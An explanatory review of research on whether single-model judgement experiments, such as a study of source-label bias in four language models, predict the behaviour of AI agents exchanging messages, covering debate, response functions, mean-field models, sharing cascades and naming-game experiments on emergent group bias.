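# Do experiments on one model judging text predict how AI agents behave when they exchange messages?

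## Judging a fixed text and exchanging messages: what differs

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to answer whatever text it receives. To study how such a model judges claims, researchers mostly use static judgement experiments, in which they give one model a fixed text, ask once for a verdict or a score, and record the answer. Nobody replies to the model, and its answer has no consequences. Researchers can change one detail and keep everything else the same to measure how that detail affects the verdict.

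Developers also run the same models as agents. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, with a role, a record of earlier messages and sometimes tools, such as a program that executes code. Several agents can work on one task by message exchange, in which each agent's messages become part of what other agents read next. The exchange usually goes in rounds, and in each round every agent reads the messages so far and answers. Static experiments are numerous, cost little and are easy to repeat. If their results also held for agents in an exchange, which is disputed, researchers could skip a lot of slow and expensive work.

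### A static experiment on source labels

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether naming a different author changes a model's opinion of a text. The four models, from late 2024 and early 2025, were OpenAI's o3-mini, China's DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2, and a large model from the French company Mistral. To produce the texts, each model wrote 50 one-paragraph statements on "the right position to hold" on each of 24 topics, including vaccination mandates, healthcare systems, climate policy and the sovereignty of Taiwan, for a total of 4,800 statements.

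Each model then rated every statement ten times, from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement), and added a very short explanation. Only the source label, the few words in the prompt that stated who had written the text, changed between the ten ratings. One version had no label. The others attributed the text to an unspecified language model, one of the four models (named with its country), "a person", or a person from the US, France or China. Most of these labels were false. With four models and 4,800 statements, this gave 192,000 assessments. The effect of a label is the mean rating with the label minus the mean rating without it.

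Without labels, the models agreed with nearly everything. Mean agreement was above 90 out of 100 for every pairing of a rating model and a writing model, and mostly around 95. Taiwan was the exception among the topics, where DeepSeek Reasoner's mean agreement with Grok 2's statements was only 56.

All four models gave lower ratings when a text was labelled as the work of "a person from China". DeepSeek Reasoner, the Chinese model, had the largest drop, 6.18 points over the whole set. On the three topics of international politics (Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza), its ratings fell by 24.43 points and Grok 2's by 14.22. The ratings of the other two models changed much less on these topics, by 2.64 points for o3-mini and 4.51 for Mistral, and Mistral's change was not statistically significant. DeepSeek Reasoner gave one statement in favour of Taiwanese independence 85 when it was attributed to "a person"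 and 0 when it was attributed to a person from China. The model explained the zero by writing that a Chinese author should hold to the One-China Principle, the position that Taiwan is part of China.

Germani and Spitale infer that the models guess what view an author of that nationality would hold, then score the text by how well it matches. They also suggest that later training may have rewarded the models for mirroring official positions on sensitive subjects. Their data do not show which explanation is right. The first does fit an odd result that involved no Chinese author. Grok 2 gave a text supporting universal public healthcare a score of 95 when it was attributed to "a person" and 0 when it was attributed to "a person from the USA".

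According to the abstract, agreement between models "breaks down" once labels appear. That is fair for Taiwan and Ukraine but too strong for the set as a whole. Ratings stayed high under most labels, and the Chinese label had no visible effect on the environmental topics.

The effect of an AI author was far smaller. When told that a language model had written the text, Mistral lowered its ratings by 0.85 points, DeepSeek Reasoner by 0.53 and Grok 2 by 0.34, while o3-mini raised its ratings by 0.60. In the University of Zurich's press release, *AI evaluates texts without bias—until source is revealed* (2025), Spitale described "a built-in distrust of machine-generated content". That is a strong phrase for shifts of less than a point, and the three models that lowered their ratings also rated texts by "a person" slightly below texts with no named author. Effects this small are visible only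 because each model gave thousands of ratings per label. An experiment with a few hundred conversations would probably miss them.

The two authors tested the models through the programming interface, which they consider closer to large-scale use than the public chat window. They warn people who use models for content moderation, information ranking and automated reviews, and they call for further work on when labels matter. In all of these uses the model judges text, and the authors make no claim about agents that reply to one another. The university advises users to remove any mention of the author, or to ask the question with and without the source and compare the answers. Both methods require a text whose author can be left out.

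### What changes in an exchange

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the move from one model to several as a shift in what is studied, from the behaviour of single models to the patterns that arise between them. This move changes at least five things in an experiment on judgement.

In an exchange, a claim comes from a participant who has a role, has written before and may read the reply. The source label in the Zurich experiment only attributes the text to someone who is absent. If an agent called "senior reviewer" declares a proof sound, a junior agent that doubts it has to tell the reviewer so. *Belief in Authority* (2026) criticizes most research on deference to authority for relying on one-shot measurements instead of sustained dialogue, and its experiments put the authority figures inside a discussion between agents. Later studies of source labels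 have begun to close this gap.

An agent that receives a message has usually given its own answer already, while a model in a static experiment has no earlier answer to defend. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), committees of two or three models form opinions independently before reading each other's arguments. With two members, each message responds directly to what its receiver has just said. For example, an agent that wrote "7" reads "you dropped a minus sign, it is −7" and must then defend its answer or give it up.

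When agents exchange messages, the text each one has to read also grows as the discussion continues. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies of debate between agents, which contain 151 distinct set-ups. In 94.7% of the set-ups, agents can draw on the messages of the current debate, usually because the earlier arguments are pasted into the prompt at each step. If three agents write 200 words each per round, an agent starting round four has 1,800 words of discussion to read, whereas a static experiment would have shown it one paragraph. In 42.4% of the set-ups, agents speak one after another, so what an agent has read also depends on its place in the speaking order.

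Agents that exchange messages also produce the text they later read. The four models in the Zurich experiment wrote the statements they rated, but all 4,800 were finished before the rating began, so no rating could alter one. In an exchange, one agent can get a date wrong in round one, a second can build an argument on it, and in round three the first may read its own mistake as another agent's evidence. According to Motger and colleagues, agents receive each other's messages verbatim in 86.1% of the set-ups. Two ratings made in separate sessions are separate observations, but two agents in one conversation have influenced each other. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) gives the standard warning that observations within one unit are not independent replicates. A hundred five-agent conversations are therefore closer to a hundred data points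 than to five hundred.

Finally, an agent may act on its verdict. If it judges a change to a program harmless, it may install the change by making a tool call, a structured output that causes other software to act. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) lists ways a model that scores well on static tests can still fail at this stage, such as leaving out a tool call it needed or inventing one.

A researcher can imitate parts of a conversation by putting a speaker's name, an earlier answer or a long discussion into a single model's prompt. A frozen transcript is a recorded conversation shown to a model that took no part in it. Every tested model can read the same words, but the other speakers cannot react to its answers. In a live exchange, every later message depends on what the tested model has just said, so two models that differ in their first answer will soon be reading different texts. *In-Situ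 Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) uses live conversations for a similar reason. It proposes to study models' fairness through their behavior in conversation with other agents rather than their answers to questions about fairness, with controlled changes to the agent's own identity and to what it knows about the other agents' identities.

### Two forms of debate

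Much of the evidence on exchanges comes from debates. Researchers use "debate" for two different arrangements, which *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), a test suite for debate methods, calls collaborative and adversarial.

In collaborative debate, each of several peer agents first answers the question alone. It then reads the others' answers and reasons and answers again, repeating this for a set number of rounds. A majority vote usually decides the group's final answer. The method goes back to *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), where it beat several single-model methods on six tasks of reasoning and factual knowledge. However, *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* cites several later comparisons in which debate did not consistently beat one well-prompted model, or a vote among repeated samples from one model.

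*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed adversarial debate as a way for people to supervise systems whose work is too complicated to check directly. Two agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The paper supports the idea with an analogy from the theory of computation. A judge with limited time who looks at an answer alone can settle questions in the class NP, roughly those where a right answer comes with a short proof that can be checked quickly. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and any amount of time. Most computer scientists believe this class is much larger than NP. The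 paper's one experiment was small. Two agents competed to convince a program that recognises handwritten digits from very few pixels, and debate raised the program's accuracy with six pixels from 59.4% to 88.9%.

Many systems mix features of judging a fixed text and exchanging messages, and Motger and colleagues found no generally accepted definition of debate in the field. In their count, the group decides the outcome in 52.3% of set-ups and a judge decides it in 39.1%.

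A static experiment on how a model rates claims closely resembles the judge's task in a debate, is less like the peer's, and has little in common with the advocate's. The judge also reads a text and gives a verdict, although the debaters have written that text to win the verdict. A peer in a collaborative debate both reads and writes, and the outcome of interest is how often it changes its answer and whether the change is for the better. An advocate argues an assigned side, so it has no answer of its own to change.

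### The response function and four senses of "carrying over"

Comparing the two settings requires a quantity that exists in both. One such quantity is the response function, which is the probability that an agent gives a certain answer, as a function of what the agent reads. The idea comes from the mathematics of networks. The tutorial *Dynamical Systems on Networks* (2014) uses a response function f(k, m) to describe the spread of an infection or a habit, where k is the number of neighbours a person has and m is the number of those neighbours who already have the infection or habit. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, measured a function of this kind for a language model deciding whether to share a post when m of the k accounts it follows have shared it. They gave the model each case 200 times and counted how often it said yes.

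Such a function can have many more inputs. Baumann and Starnini name the post's content, the agent's memory, persona and incentives, and the underlying model, and they point out that each variable a researcher leaves out could make the prediction less accurate. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a different set: peer support, the claim's credibility, its source's expertise, and the agent's prior beliefs.

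For judgements of a statement, let f(s, a, h) be the probability that an agent accepts statement s when its author or speaker is a and the agent has the history h behind it. The effect of naming the author is then

Δ(h) = f(s, a, h) − f(s, no author, h).

A static experiment measures Δ(∅), the effect with an empty history. (The Zurich experiment subtracted mean ratings instead of probabilities.) In an exchange, the history h is not empty, and in a live exchange the researcher does not choose it, because it contains the agents' own earlier answers.

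That an effect is real in one setting does not settle whether it holds in another. Methodologists treat this as a separate question, external validity, and *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) applies it to experiments on AI, chiefly to ask whether a result from a small model holds for a large one. For static results and message exchange, "carrying over" can mean four things:

- Direction: Δ(h) has the same sign as Δ(∅). A label that lowers acceptance of a bare text also lowers acceptance of a message.
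- Size: Δ(h) is close to Δ(∅), within a margin that the researcher has fixed in advance.
- Ranking of models: the models that react most to the label in the static experiment also react most in the exchange.
- Group outcome: a calculation that starts from the static response function correctly predicts where the whole group ends up.

Even within one static experiment, the direction of an effect can change with the topic. In Germani and Spitale's experiment, the Chinese label lowered DeepSeek Reasoner's ratings by 23.19 points on the war in Ukraine and raised them by 1.17 points on the war in Gaza.

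An invented example shows how the senses differ. Suppose researchers label statements "an AI wrote this" and test two models on them, first presenting the statements alone and then as messages in a three-agent discussion. The table gives the share of statements that each model accepts.

| Model and setting | No label | AI label | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, static | 80% | 60% | −20 points |
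| Model A, exchange | 78% | 74% | −4 points |
| Model B, static | 80% | 72% | −8 points |
| Model B, exchange | 79% | 70% | −9 points |

The AI-author label still lowers model A's acceptance in discussion, but only by a fifth as much as it does on bare statements. For model B, the effect is about the same size in both settings. As a result, the label affects A more on bare statements but B more in discussion, and a buyer who used the bare-statement results to pick the less biased model for discussion would have picked the wrong one.

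Even if a label changes each agent's answers by exactly as much as in the static experiment, the group outcome can differ. Suppose three copies of model A decide by majority, and each accepts a statement with its static probability p, which is 80% without the label and 60% with it. If the three decide independently, the majority accepts with probability 3p² − 2p³, which is 89.6% without the label and 64.8% with it. If the second and third agents copy the first, the group accepts whenever the first does, which is 80% of the time without the label and 60% with it. Each agent's own acceptance rate is the same in both cases. Predicting the group outcome therefore also requires knowing how far each answer depends on the others, which a static experiment with one reader and no peers does not measure.

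## The case that single-model results carry over

Researchers who expect single-model results to carry over start from the fact that a model's prompt alone determines the probability of each possible answer, as long as the model's weights and settings stay the same. In a group, software builds each agent's next prompt from the other agents' answers, following rules the researcher wrote. Someone who has measured how one agent answers every prompt that could come up can therefore compute how the group will behave without running it.

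Social scientists have long tried to predict how a group will behave from how its members behave individually. This is hard with people because researchers can rarely measure how a person would respond to each social situation, and people may behave differently in a laboratory than outside it. Baumann and Starnini argue that language models remove both difficulties. A researcher can describe any situation in a prompt, repeat the question hundreds of times and change one detail at a time, and the model will answer a given prompt with the same probabilities whether it is tested alone or placed in a population.

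The argument's logic is hard to fault. The dispute is about how many prompts a researcher would have to measure and how anyone can know that the list is complete.

This argument is about the last of the four senses of carrying over, correct prediction of the group's outcome. The usual static judgement experiment is not enough for this, because it measures the model's answer only when it has heard nothing from peers. To predict the group's outcome, the researcher also has to tell the single agent what invented peers have said or done, and measure its answer again for each report.

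### Groups in which every agent sees all the others

Early support came from very simple groups. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) had agents choose between two meaningless options, "k" and "z". At each step, the software picked one agent at random, showed it a list of all the other agents and their current choices, and asked which option it would support. The agents had no memory, and the prompt did not include the agent's own last choice. The two names swapped places at random to cancel any preference for a letter.

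One formula described the answers of nine of the ten models well. Let m be the majority margin, which is the share of agents that support the first option minus the share that support the second. The probability that an agent picks the first option is then

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1],

where tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. The number β, which the researchers call the majority force, differs from model to model. At β = 0 the agent is tossing a coin, and at a very high β it always joins the majority. The same formula describes how the atoms in a simple model of a magnet line up. In a press release, the University of Konstanz's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, De Marzo said that all the models "followed the same mathematical law that physicists have used for a century". In the paper's earlier version, GPT-3.5 Turbo did not fit it.

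A mean-field calculation needs only the formula. Mean-field theory, a method from physics, replaces an atom's particular neighbours, or here an agent's particular peers, with an average. For a group in which everyone sees everyone, the calculation puts the current margin into the formula to get the share of agents that will choose the first option, converts that share back into a margin, and repeats until the number stops changing. The end point satisfies m = tanh(βm), and a majority can persist only if β is greater than 1. Suppose that β is 2 and 60% of the agents support the first option. The formula gives 69% for the next turn, then 82%, 93% and 97%, and settles at about 98%. If β is 0.8, the same group goes from 60% to 58%, 56% and 55%, and ends in an even split.

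Complete agreement requires a higher β, because occasional choices against the majority can keep a large group from becoming unanimous. According to De Marzo and colleagues, β has to exceed roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size. In simulations with 50 agents, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

For most models, β also fell as the group grew. It dropped below the required value at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. A prediction for a group of 500 based on β measured in a group of ten would have been wrong, even with the same model, options and majority size.

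In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) repeated the measurement on six models and traced the decline to the long list of names. GPT-4o's β stopped falling when the prompt also gave the totals for each option. The β of Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's chat model did not fall even without the totals. De Marzo and colleagues had found that models count long lists about as well as short ones if the prompt asks only for a count. The weakness seems to arise when a model has to make a choice that depends on a count the prompt doesn't ask for. Researchers who use single-agent results to predict group behavior therefore also have to measure the effect of the prompt's layout.

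The same method works when agents have preferences. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, gave nine models 100 pairs of positions, such as renewable energy against fossil fuels, and added a bias h to the formula:

P(m) = ½[tanh(β(m + h)) + 1].

For each β, the theory gives a limit on the bias h. Below this limit, a group that starts on the side its members disfavour will stay there. At β = 2 the limit is about 0.27. An agent with h = 0.2 picks its favoured side 69% of the time when its peers are evenly split, yet a group of such agents that starts with 95% on the other side stays at about 94%. With h = 0.3, the agent picks its favoured side 77% of the time, and a group with the same starting split moves to its favoured side.

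To check the limit, the researchers took 20 pairs of positions per model and ran ten simulations of each pair, starting with 95% of the agents on the disfavoured side. The calculated limit correctly separated the pairs where the group stayed on that side from those where it moved to the other. The theory also predicted how many agents who never change their choice are needed to tip a group, and the observed numbers clustered around the predictions.

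De Marzo and colleagues calculated where groups would go wrong from the way single agents respond to a list of peers. The preference an agent shows when it has no majority to follow does not predict the group's behavior. They conclude that aligning individual agents gives no guarantee about the group.

### Cascades on a network

In all these groups, every agent sees the whole group. On a social network, users see only the accounts they follow, and one user may follow five accounts while another follows 150. Baumann and Starnini tested whether single-agent measurements still predict the outcome on such networks. They simulated networks of 1,000 agents, all running on mistral:7b, a small open model. They prompted the model to act as a social media user "that tries to maximize engagement", showed it a post, told it that m of the k peers it followed supported the post, and asked it to answer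 yes or no to whether it would reshare the post.

There were four posts: that migration must be limited, that migration must be stopped, that the police should be defunded, and that everybody should have the right to own a gun. A cascade began with a few randomly chosen agents, the seeds, that had already shared the post. In each round, the software asked every agent with a contact that had shared the post since the agent's last decision whether it would share the post too. An agent that declined could be asked again in a later round, but one that shared could not undo it. The cascade ended after a round in which no more agents shared the post.

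The two researchers used three kinds of network. Two had random links, with an average of two contacts per agent in one and five in the other. The third averaged about six, but most of its agents had three to five contacts while a few hubs had far more, up to 155. For nearly every combination of post and network, the researchers ran 100 live cascades at each of 12 seed shares. They define the tipping point as the seed share at which a cascade reaches half of the agents.

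Separately, they measured one agent's response function f(m, k), with 200 queries for each combination of m and k and for 147 values of k up to 155. This gives each probability with a standard error of at most 0.035. The step from these probabilities to a cascade goes as follows:

1. Combine the repeated decisions. An agent with m sharing contacts has had m chances to share, so the probability that it has done so by then is F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)]. With a 10% chance at the first exposure and 30% at the second, F is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7, or 37%.
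2. Assume that every link leads to a sharer with the same unknown probability q. This is the mean-field step, in which average contacts take the place of an agent's actual ones. The number of sharers among an agent's contacts then follows the same distribution as the number of heads in a series of tosses with a biased coin.
3. Average F over these numbers and over agents with different k. Agents with many contacts weigh more, because more links lead to them. Call the result A(q). If a share s of the agents are seeds, then q = s + (1 − s) × A(q).
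4. Start from q = 0, compute the right-hand side, put the result back in as the new q, and repeat until it stops changing. The final q gives the share of all agents that end up sharing.

On the two denser networks, the equation in step 3 has a solution with few sharers as long as s is small. At the tipping point this solution disappears, leaving only one in which most agents share. The theory assumes that the network has few short loops and that an agent's number of contacts is unrelated to how many contacts its neighbours have. Both assumptions are nearly true of these networks.

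The predicted tipping points were close to those in the live cascades. On the network with five contacts on average, the cascades tipped at seed shares between 5.9% and 20.6%, depending on the post, and the predicted range was 5.8% to 21.1%. On the network with hubs, they tipped between 5.6% and 14.7%, and the predicted range was 4.4% to 13.3%. Baumann and Starnini attribute the remaining deviations near the tipping points to the limited size of the networks.

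The two authors write that this agreement is to be expected. Every agent in the simulation answers the same prompt they had measured, without memory, so replacing the model with a random draw from f should change nothing. Yet the posts on defunding the police and on limiting migration spread slightly earlier in the live simulations than a random draw from f predicts, which is a little odd, and the authors give no explanation. Errors in a few important values of f may be enough to explain this, since cascades are very sensitive to small errors near the tipping point.

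### What happens if the measurement ignores the number of contacts

The predictions that failed are more informative. Baumann and Starnini say their result holds only if the measurement covers everything in the prompt that the agent responds to. Their agents responded to the number of contacts as well as the fraction who had reshared the post. When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had reshared it, the probability that the agent would too was at most 0.01, but when 20 of 100 had, the probability was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. Trouble reading a long list cannot explain this difference, because the prompt stated both numbers outright.

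The size of a cascade can depend a lot on k, the number of accounts each agent follows. For the post on defunding the police, an agent with one sharing contact shared with a probability of 0.69 if it followed two accounts and 0.23 if it followed three. In a branching network with no loops where every agent has three contacts, a single seed exposes three agents. Each of them that shares exposes two more, and every exposed agent sees exactly one sharer among its three contacts. The correct probability is therefore 0.23 throughout. A researcher who had measured only agents with two contacts and assumed that k does not matter would use 0.69. The table gives the expected number of new sharers in 1,000 such cascades.

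| | Response measured at k = 3 (0.23) | Response that ignores k (0.69) |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Round 1 | 690 | 2,070 |
| Round 2 | 317 | 2,857 |
| Round 3 | 146 | 3,942 |
| Total | 2,153 | 9,869 |

With the right response, each round after the first brings 2 × 0.23 = 0.46 times as many new sharers as the one before, so the post dies out, whereas with the wrong response the factor is 1.38 and the post keeps spreading. An error about one agent's decision therefore becomes an error about whether a large cascade happens. The post itself can matter just as much. For the gun post, the measured probability of sharing when one of three contacts has shared it is 0.82, which gives a factor of 1.64, so that post would in fact spread.

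Baumann and Starnini tried two shortcuts of this kind on their own networks. The first averaged the measured responses over k, the number of contacts an agent has, so that an agent reacted only to the fraction of its contacts that had shared. On the network with hubs, this average predicted that a seed share of 1% or less would set off a large cascade, while the full response put the required share at 4% to 13%. Agents with ten or more contacts made up 11% of that network but carried 94% of the weight in the average, and they need a smaller fraction of sharers to be convinced. On the sparsest network, the error for the gun post went the other way, and the average failed to predict a cascade that happened.

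The second shortcut applied the response of an agent with 155 contacts to every agent, as if the researchers had tested only one large group. If agents reacted to the fraction of sharers, every post spread throughout every network from a seed share of 0.5%, whereas if they reacted to the count, the posts hardly spread beyond the seeds. A researcher can't correct such a prediction afterwards with a factor computed from the network, because the size of the error differed between posts by a factor of about two even when dependence on k was equally strong.

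### Memory, personas and other models

The agents in these cascades had no memory, read no free text and shared the same minimal persona. All the results come from one small model, one prompt and four posts. Researchers could remove some of these limits by measuring more variables, but the number of queries would grow quickly.

Even the basic measurement takes many queries. An agent with k contacts can see k different counts above zero, and each count takes 200 queries. Covering all agents with up to ten contacts therefore takes 11,000 queries. Going up to 155 contacts took Baumann and Starnini about two million per post, and going up to 1,000 would take about 100 million. Running the group directly can take fewer. On the network with hubs, the software asks each agent at most once per contact, so one live cascade needs at most about 6,000 queries, and two million would cover more than 300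 cascades. The measurement is worthwhile for someone who wants to compare many networks and seed shares, since each further prediction requires no new queries.

Itkin uses far fewer queries, a few hundred to a few thousand, by fitting a curve with two to twelve parameters to one model's decisions. This works well if all agents react to the same figure for the whole population, such as an inflation rate, because the error shrinks with the square root of the group's size. If agents react to their own neighbours or community, the error stops shrinking as the group grows. The curve also depends on easily overlooked settings. In a simulated economy, the correlation between unemployment and inflation was either −0.43 or −0.73, depending on whether the prompt told the model to reason before deciding.

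In principle, a researcher can cover other models by repeating the measurement for each one. Adding personas or source labels also multiplies the number of queries. Testing every combination of ten personas and five labels would turn two million queries into 100 million.

Agents with memory are harder to measure, but researchers have done it for a short memory. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied agents that meet in pairs and score points if both say the same one of two words. Each agent remembers both words said in each of its last five meetings. This gives 1,365 possible memories, and the researchers measured the model's response to every one. They read the probabilities of the two words directly from the model's output instead of sampling hundreds of answers, so each memory needed only one query. Simulations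 that used these stored probabilities closely matched simulations with live models, including cases in which the group settled on a word that its members had at first disfavoured. Doubling the memory to ten meetings would raise the number of possible memories to about 1.4 million, but that may be unnecessary. When Itkin measured how DeepSeek's model updated an attitude, past interactions together had 47% of the weight of the current one, and their influence vanished after a few steps.

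Memory can also make the averaging in mean-field theory inaccurate. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used the stored responses to simulate networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network. In the other two, both with GPT-4o, the winner changed between networks. "She" beat "he" in every large group in which any agent could meet any other, but "he" won every time with 100,000 agents that each had four fixed partners. Agents that keep meeting the same partners build up matching memories, which an average over the whole population cannot represent. Researchers can avoid this problem without querying the model again by simulating the stored responses on the actual network, as Passaro and colleagues did.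 However, they did not run live models on these networks to confirm the result.

Baumann and Starnini suggest adding such variables one at a time, first a response for each persona and then one that depends on the agent's history, until the predicted and simulated groups agree. This is sensible, but it gives up part of the original promise, because the only way to check whether the list of variables is complete is to run some live groups and compare them with the predictions.

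### Free text

Extra measurements help least when agents exchange free text. A researcher can list every pair of numbers that an agent in the cascades might read, but not every argument that another agent might write. The best available substitute is to measure the average response to a sample of typical messages, which have to come from agents like those in the group.

*Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) studied a single exchange between two models. The models classified the same text separately, for example as literal or sarcastic. When they disagreed, one read the other's label and explanation and classified the text again. The researchers scored the shift in its answers from 0 (no influence) to 1, and most scores for the larger models were above 0.5. A model's confidence when working alone did not protect it from influence. Gemma 3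 27B gave the same answer ten times out of ten on 99.95% of the sarcasm texts, but its average score was 0.89 after it read a disagreeing peer's response.

The effect also depended on which two models met. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, was 17% to 79% less open to influence from other models than from a copy of itself. Laustsen and colleagues therefore conclude that developers must test models in the combinations they will use. If agents see only counts, one response per model is enough, because they can't tell which models were counted. If they read each other's explanations, five models make 25 pairings of reader and writer to test. However, scores varied about twice as much between readers as between writers, so measuring each reader against a few writers might capture a good part of the effect.

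In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) studied longer exchanges. They ran more than 10,000 groups, typically of 32 agents. Over eight rounds, the agents sent each other short messages stating a position and one reason for it. Given the starting opinions, a model with a few parameters, again borrowed from the physics of magnets, predicted how opinions would change. It worked on new questions and on types of network it had not been fitted to, and it beat the standard alternatives. Free text evidently does not make groups unpredictable. But El and colleagues estimated the parameters from opinion changes observed in running groups, so their results do not show that testing isolated agents would have been enough.

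## The case that interaction has to be measured directly

Other researchers hold that tests of single models leave out what happens when agents respond to one another, so the only way to learn how a group behaves is to run the group. Their two main arguments are that groups show biases their members do not show alone, and that scores from static tests may be too unstable to support any prediction.

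Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) make the first argument most strongly in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, where they write that a group's behavior "cannot be predicted from the behavior of its constituent agents" and ask developers to test each group as a whole. They built 20 groups, each made up of three different models. Each group read people's profiles and predicted either whether a person earned more than $50,000 or whether a bank customer would default. The models discussed each profile for up to five rounds, nearly always until all three agreed. The researchers measured bias partly by the gap between a group's accuracy for men and its accuracy for women.

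On the income task, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Nemo had gaps of 10.8 to 11.5 percentage points when they worked alone and 13.3 or 13.6 points together, depending on how the discussion was organised. Another trio had gaps of 9.5 to 10.9 points alone and 9.2 or 7.7 together. The typical change was small, with the median accuracy gap shrinking by 3% on income and 8% on credit. In extreme cases a measure of bias grew about tenfold, but Madigan and colleagues divide each change by the single model's bias, which produces huge ratios when that bias is close to zero.

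The individual examples are also imprecise. The income task used 488 profiles, so the accuracy gap between men and women has a standard error of about 3.6 points even with equal numbers of each. Comparisons between groups and single models are somewhat more precise because both judged the same profiles. The larger problem is that the study compared each group only with its members' answers when alone and did not measure how a member reacts to a peer who disagrees. Bias measured alone was a poor guide to bias in a group, but the experiment does not show that group bias "cannot be predicted".

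### The naming game

Better evidence comes from the naming game, an experiment on how a group without a leader settles on a shared word. Researchers had already played it with people. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 copies of one model play it as follows:

1. The software picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent receives the rules, the permitted names in random order, and a record of its last five meetings: what it said, what its partner said, whether the two matched, and the points. At the start the record is empty.
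3. Both agents choose a name at the same time.
4. If the names match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
5. The software adds the meeting to both records and picks the next pair.

The prompt mentions a partner but no group, and nothing rewards agreement beyond the pair. Even so, groups of up to 200 agents came to agree on a single name.

If agents have no preference between two names, each name should win about half of the games. The researchers asked each of four models 5,000 to 10,000 times for its first choice between the letters Q and M, with an empty record. None had a statistically significant preference. In the groups, however, one letter won more often than the other with every model.

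For Llama 3.1 70B, the researchers traced the bias to the third meeting. The model chose M 50.8% of the time in its first meeting and 48.7% in its second, averaged over the four possible records. It chose M 56.3% of the time in the third, averaged over the eight most likely records. Agents mostly repeat a name that has just worked and switch after a failure, but they don't treat the two letters alike. In the table, X stands for either letter.

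| Record after two meetings | Picks X next if X is M | Picks X next if X is Q |
|---|---|---|
| Said X and failed, then said the other letter and failed | 84.8% | 45.1% |
| Matched on X, then said X and failed | 15.9% | 6.4% |
| Said the other letter and failed, then matched on X | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Matched on X twice | 99.9% | 98.9% |

M has the advantage in every row, and its advantage is by far the largest after two failures. Agents therefore succeed more often with M, and those successes accumulate in their records. The bias toward M became so strong that Llama 3.1 groups switched to it on their own even when the researchers had started them in full agreement on Q.

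A test of 10,000 first choices can miss a preference of one percentage point or less, which a group may then amplify. But the difference in the first row is about 40 points, so a hidden first preference is unlikely to be the main cause. First preferences do decide some games. When agents could choose any letter, groups always settled on A, which single agents also overwhelmingly picked.

Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude that group bias is "not easily deducible from analyzing isolated agents". But every number in the table is a single agent's answer to a given record, so obtaining it doesn't require running a group.

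### Groups that overturn their members' preference

Flint and colleagues replaced the letters with socially loaded words such as "her" and "his". Their team largely overlaps with the one whose stored responses the previous section described. They simulated groups of 24 agents, with 1,000 runs for each combination of four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B) and eleven word pairs. They use "bias" to mean only a preference for one of two equally suitable words.

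Some groups strengthened a preference their members already had, some developed one from a neutral start, and others settled on the word their members had liked less. A single Llama agent prefers "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to agree on "gay". First choices also didn't predict how groups of different models would differ. All four models had nearly the same first preference between "her" and "his", yet QwQ-32B and Phi-4 groups settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his".

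The outcome also depends on the size of the group. With GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", "African" won 59.9% of the runs in groups of three, 72.0% in groups of ten, 98.1% in groups of 100 and all of them in groups of 1,000. The group size at which one word always wins ranged from two agents (Llama, "short" and "tall") to about 10,000 (QwQ-32B, "Black" and "White"). Even a direct test with ten agents can therefore be a poor predictor of how a thousand will behave.

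### What the full response function predicts

These results rule out predicting a group's behavior from its members' first preference, but not from their full response function, which includes the effect of memory. Flint and colleagues used stored responses for all 1,000 runs per word pair, so they computed even the reversals from single-model measurements.

The close match with live groups rests on three cases, including Llama with "straight" and "gay". The team also compared the stored probabilities with 1,000 live answers for each of 64 records of three meetings. They differed significantly for four of the 64 records, and chance alone would produce about three such differences.

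For very large groups, Flint and colleagues derived an equation. Let q(i) be the probability that an agent with record i says the first word, and let x_k be the share of agents with record k. When an agent with record i meets one with record j, q gives the probability of each pair of words they might say. The new meeting pushes the oldest one out of a full record, so each outcome leads to one definite new record. Call the probability that the first agent ends up with record k P_k(i, j). The share of agents with that record then changes at the rate

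dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j).

The first term counts the agents that leave record k, and the double sum counts those that arrive at it. Everything in P_k comes from q, the single agent's response function.

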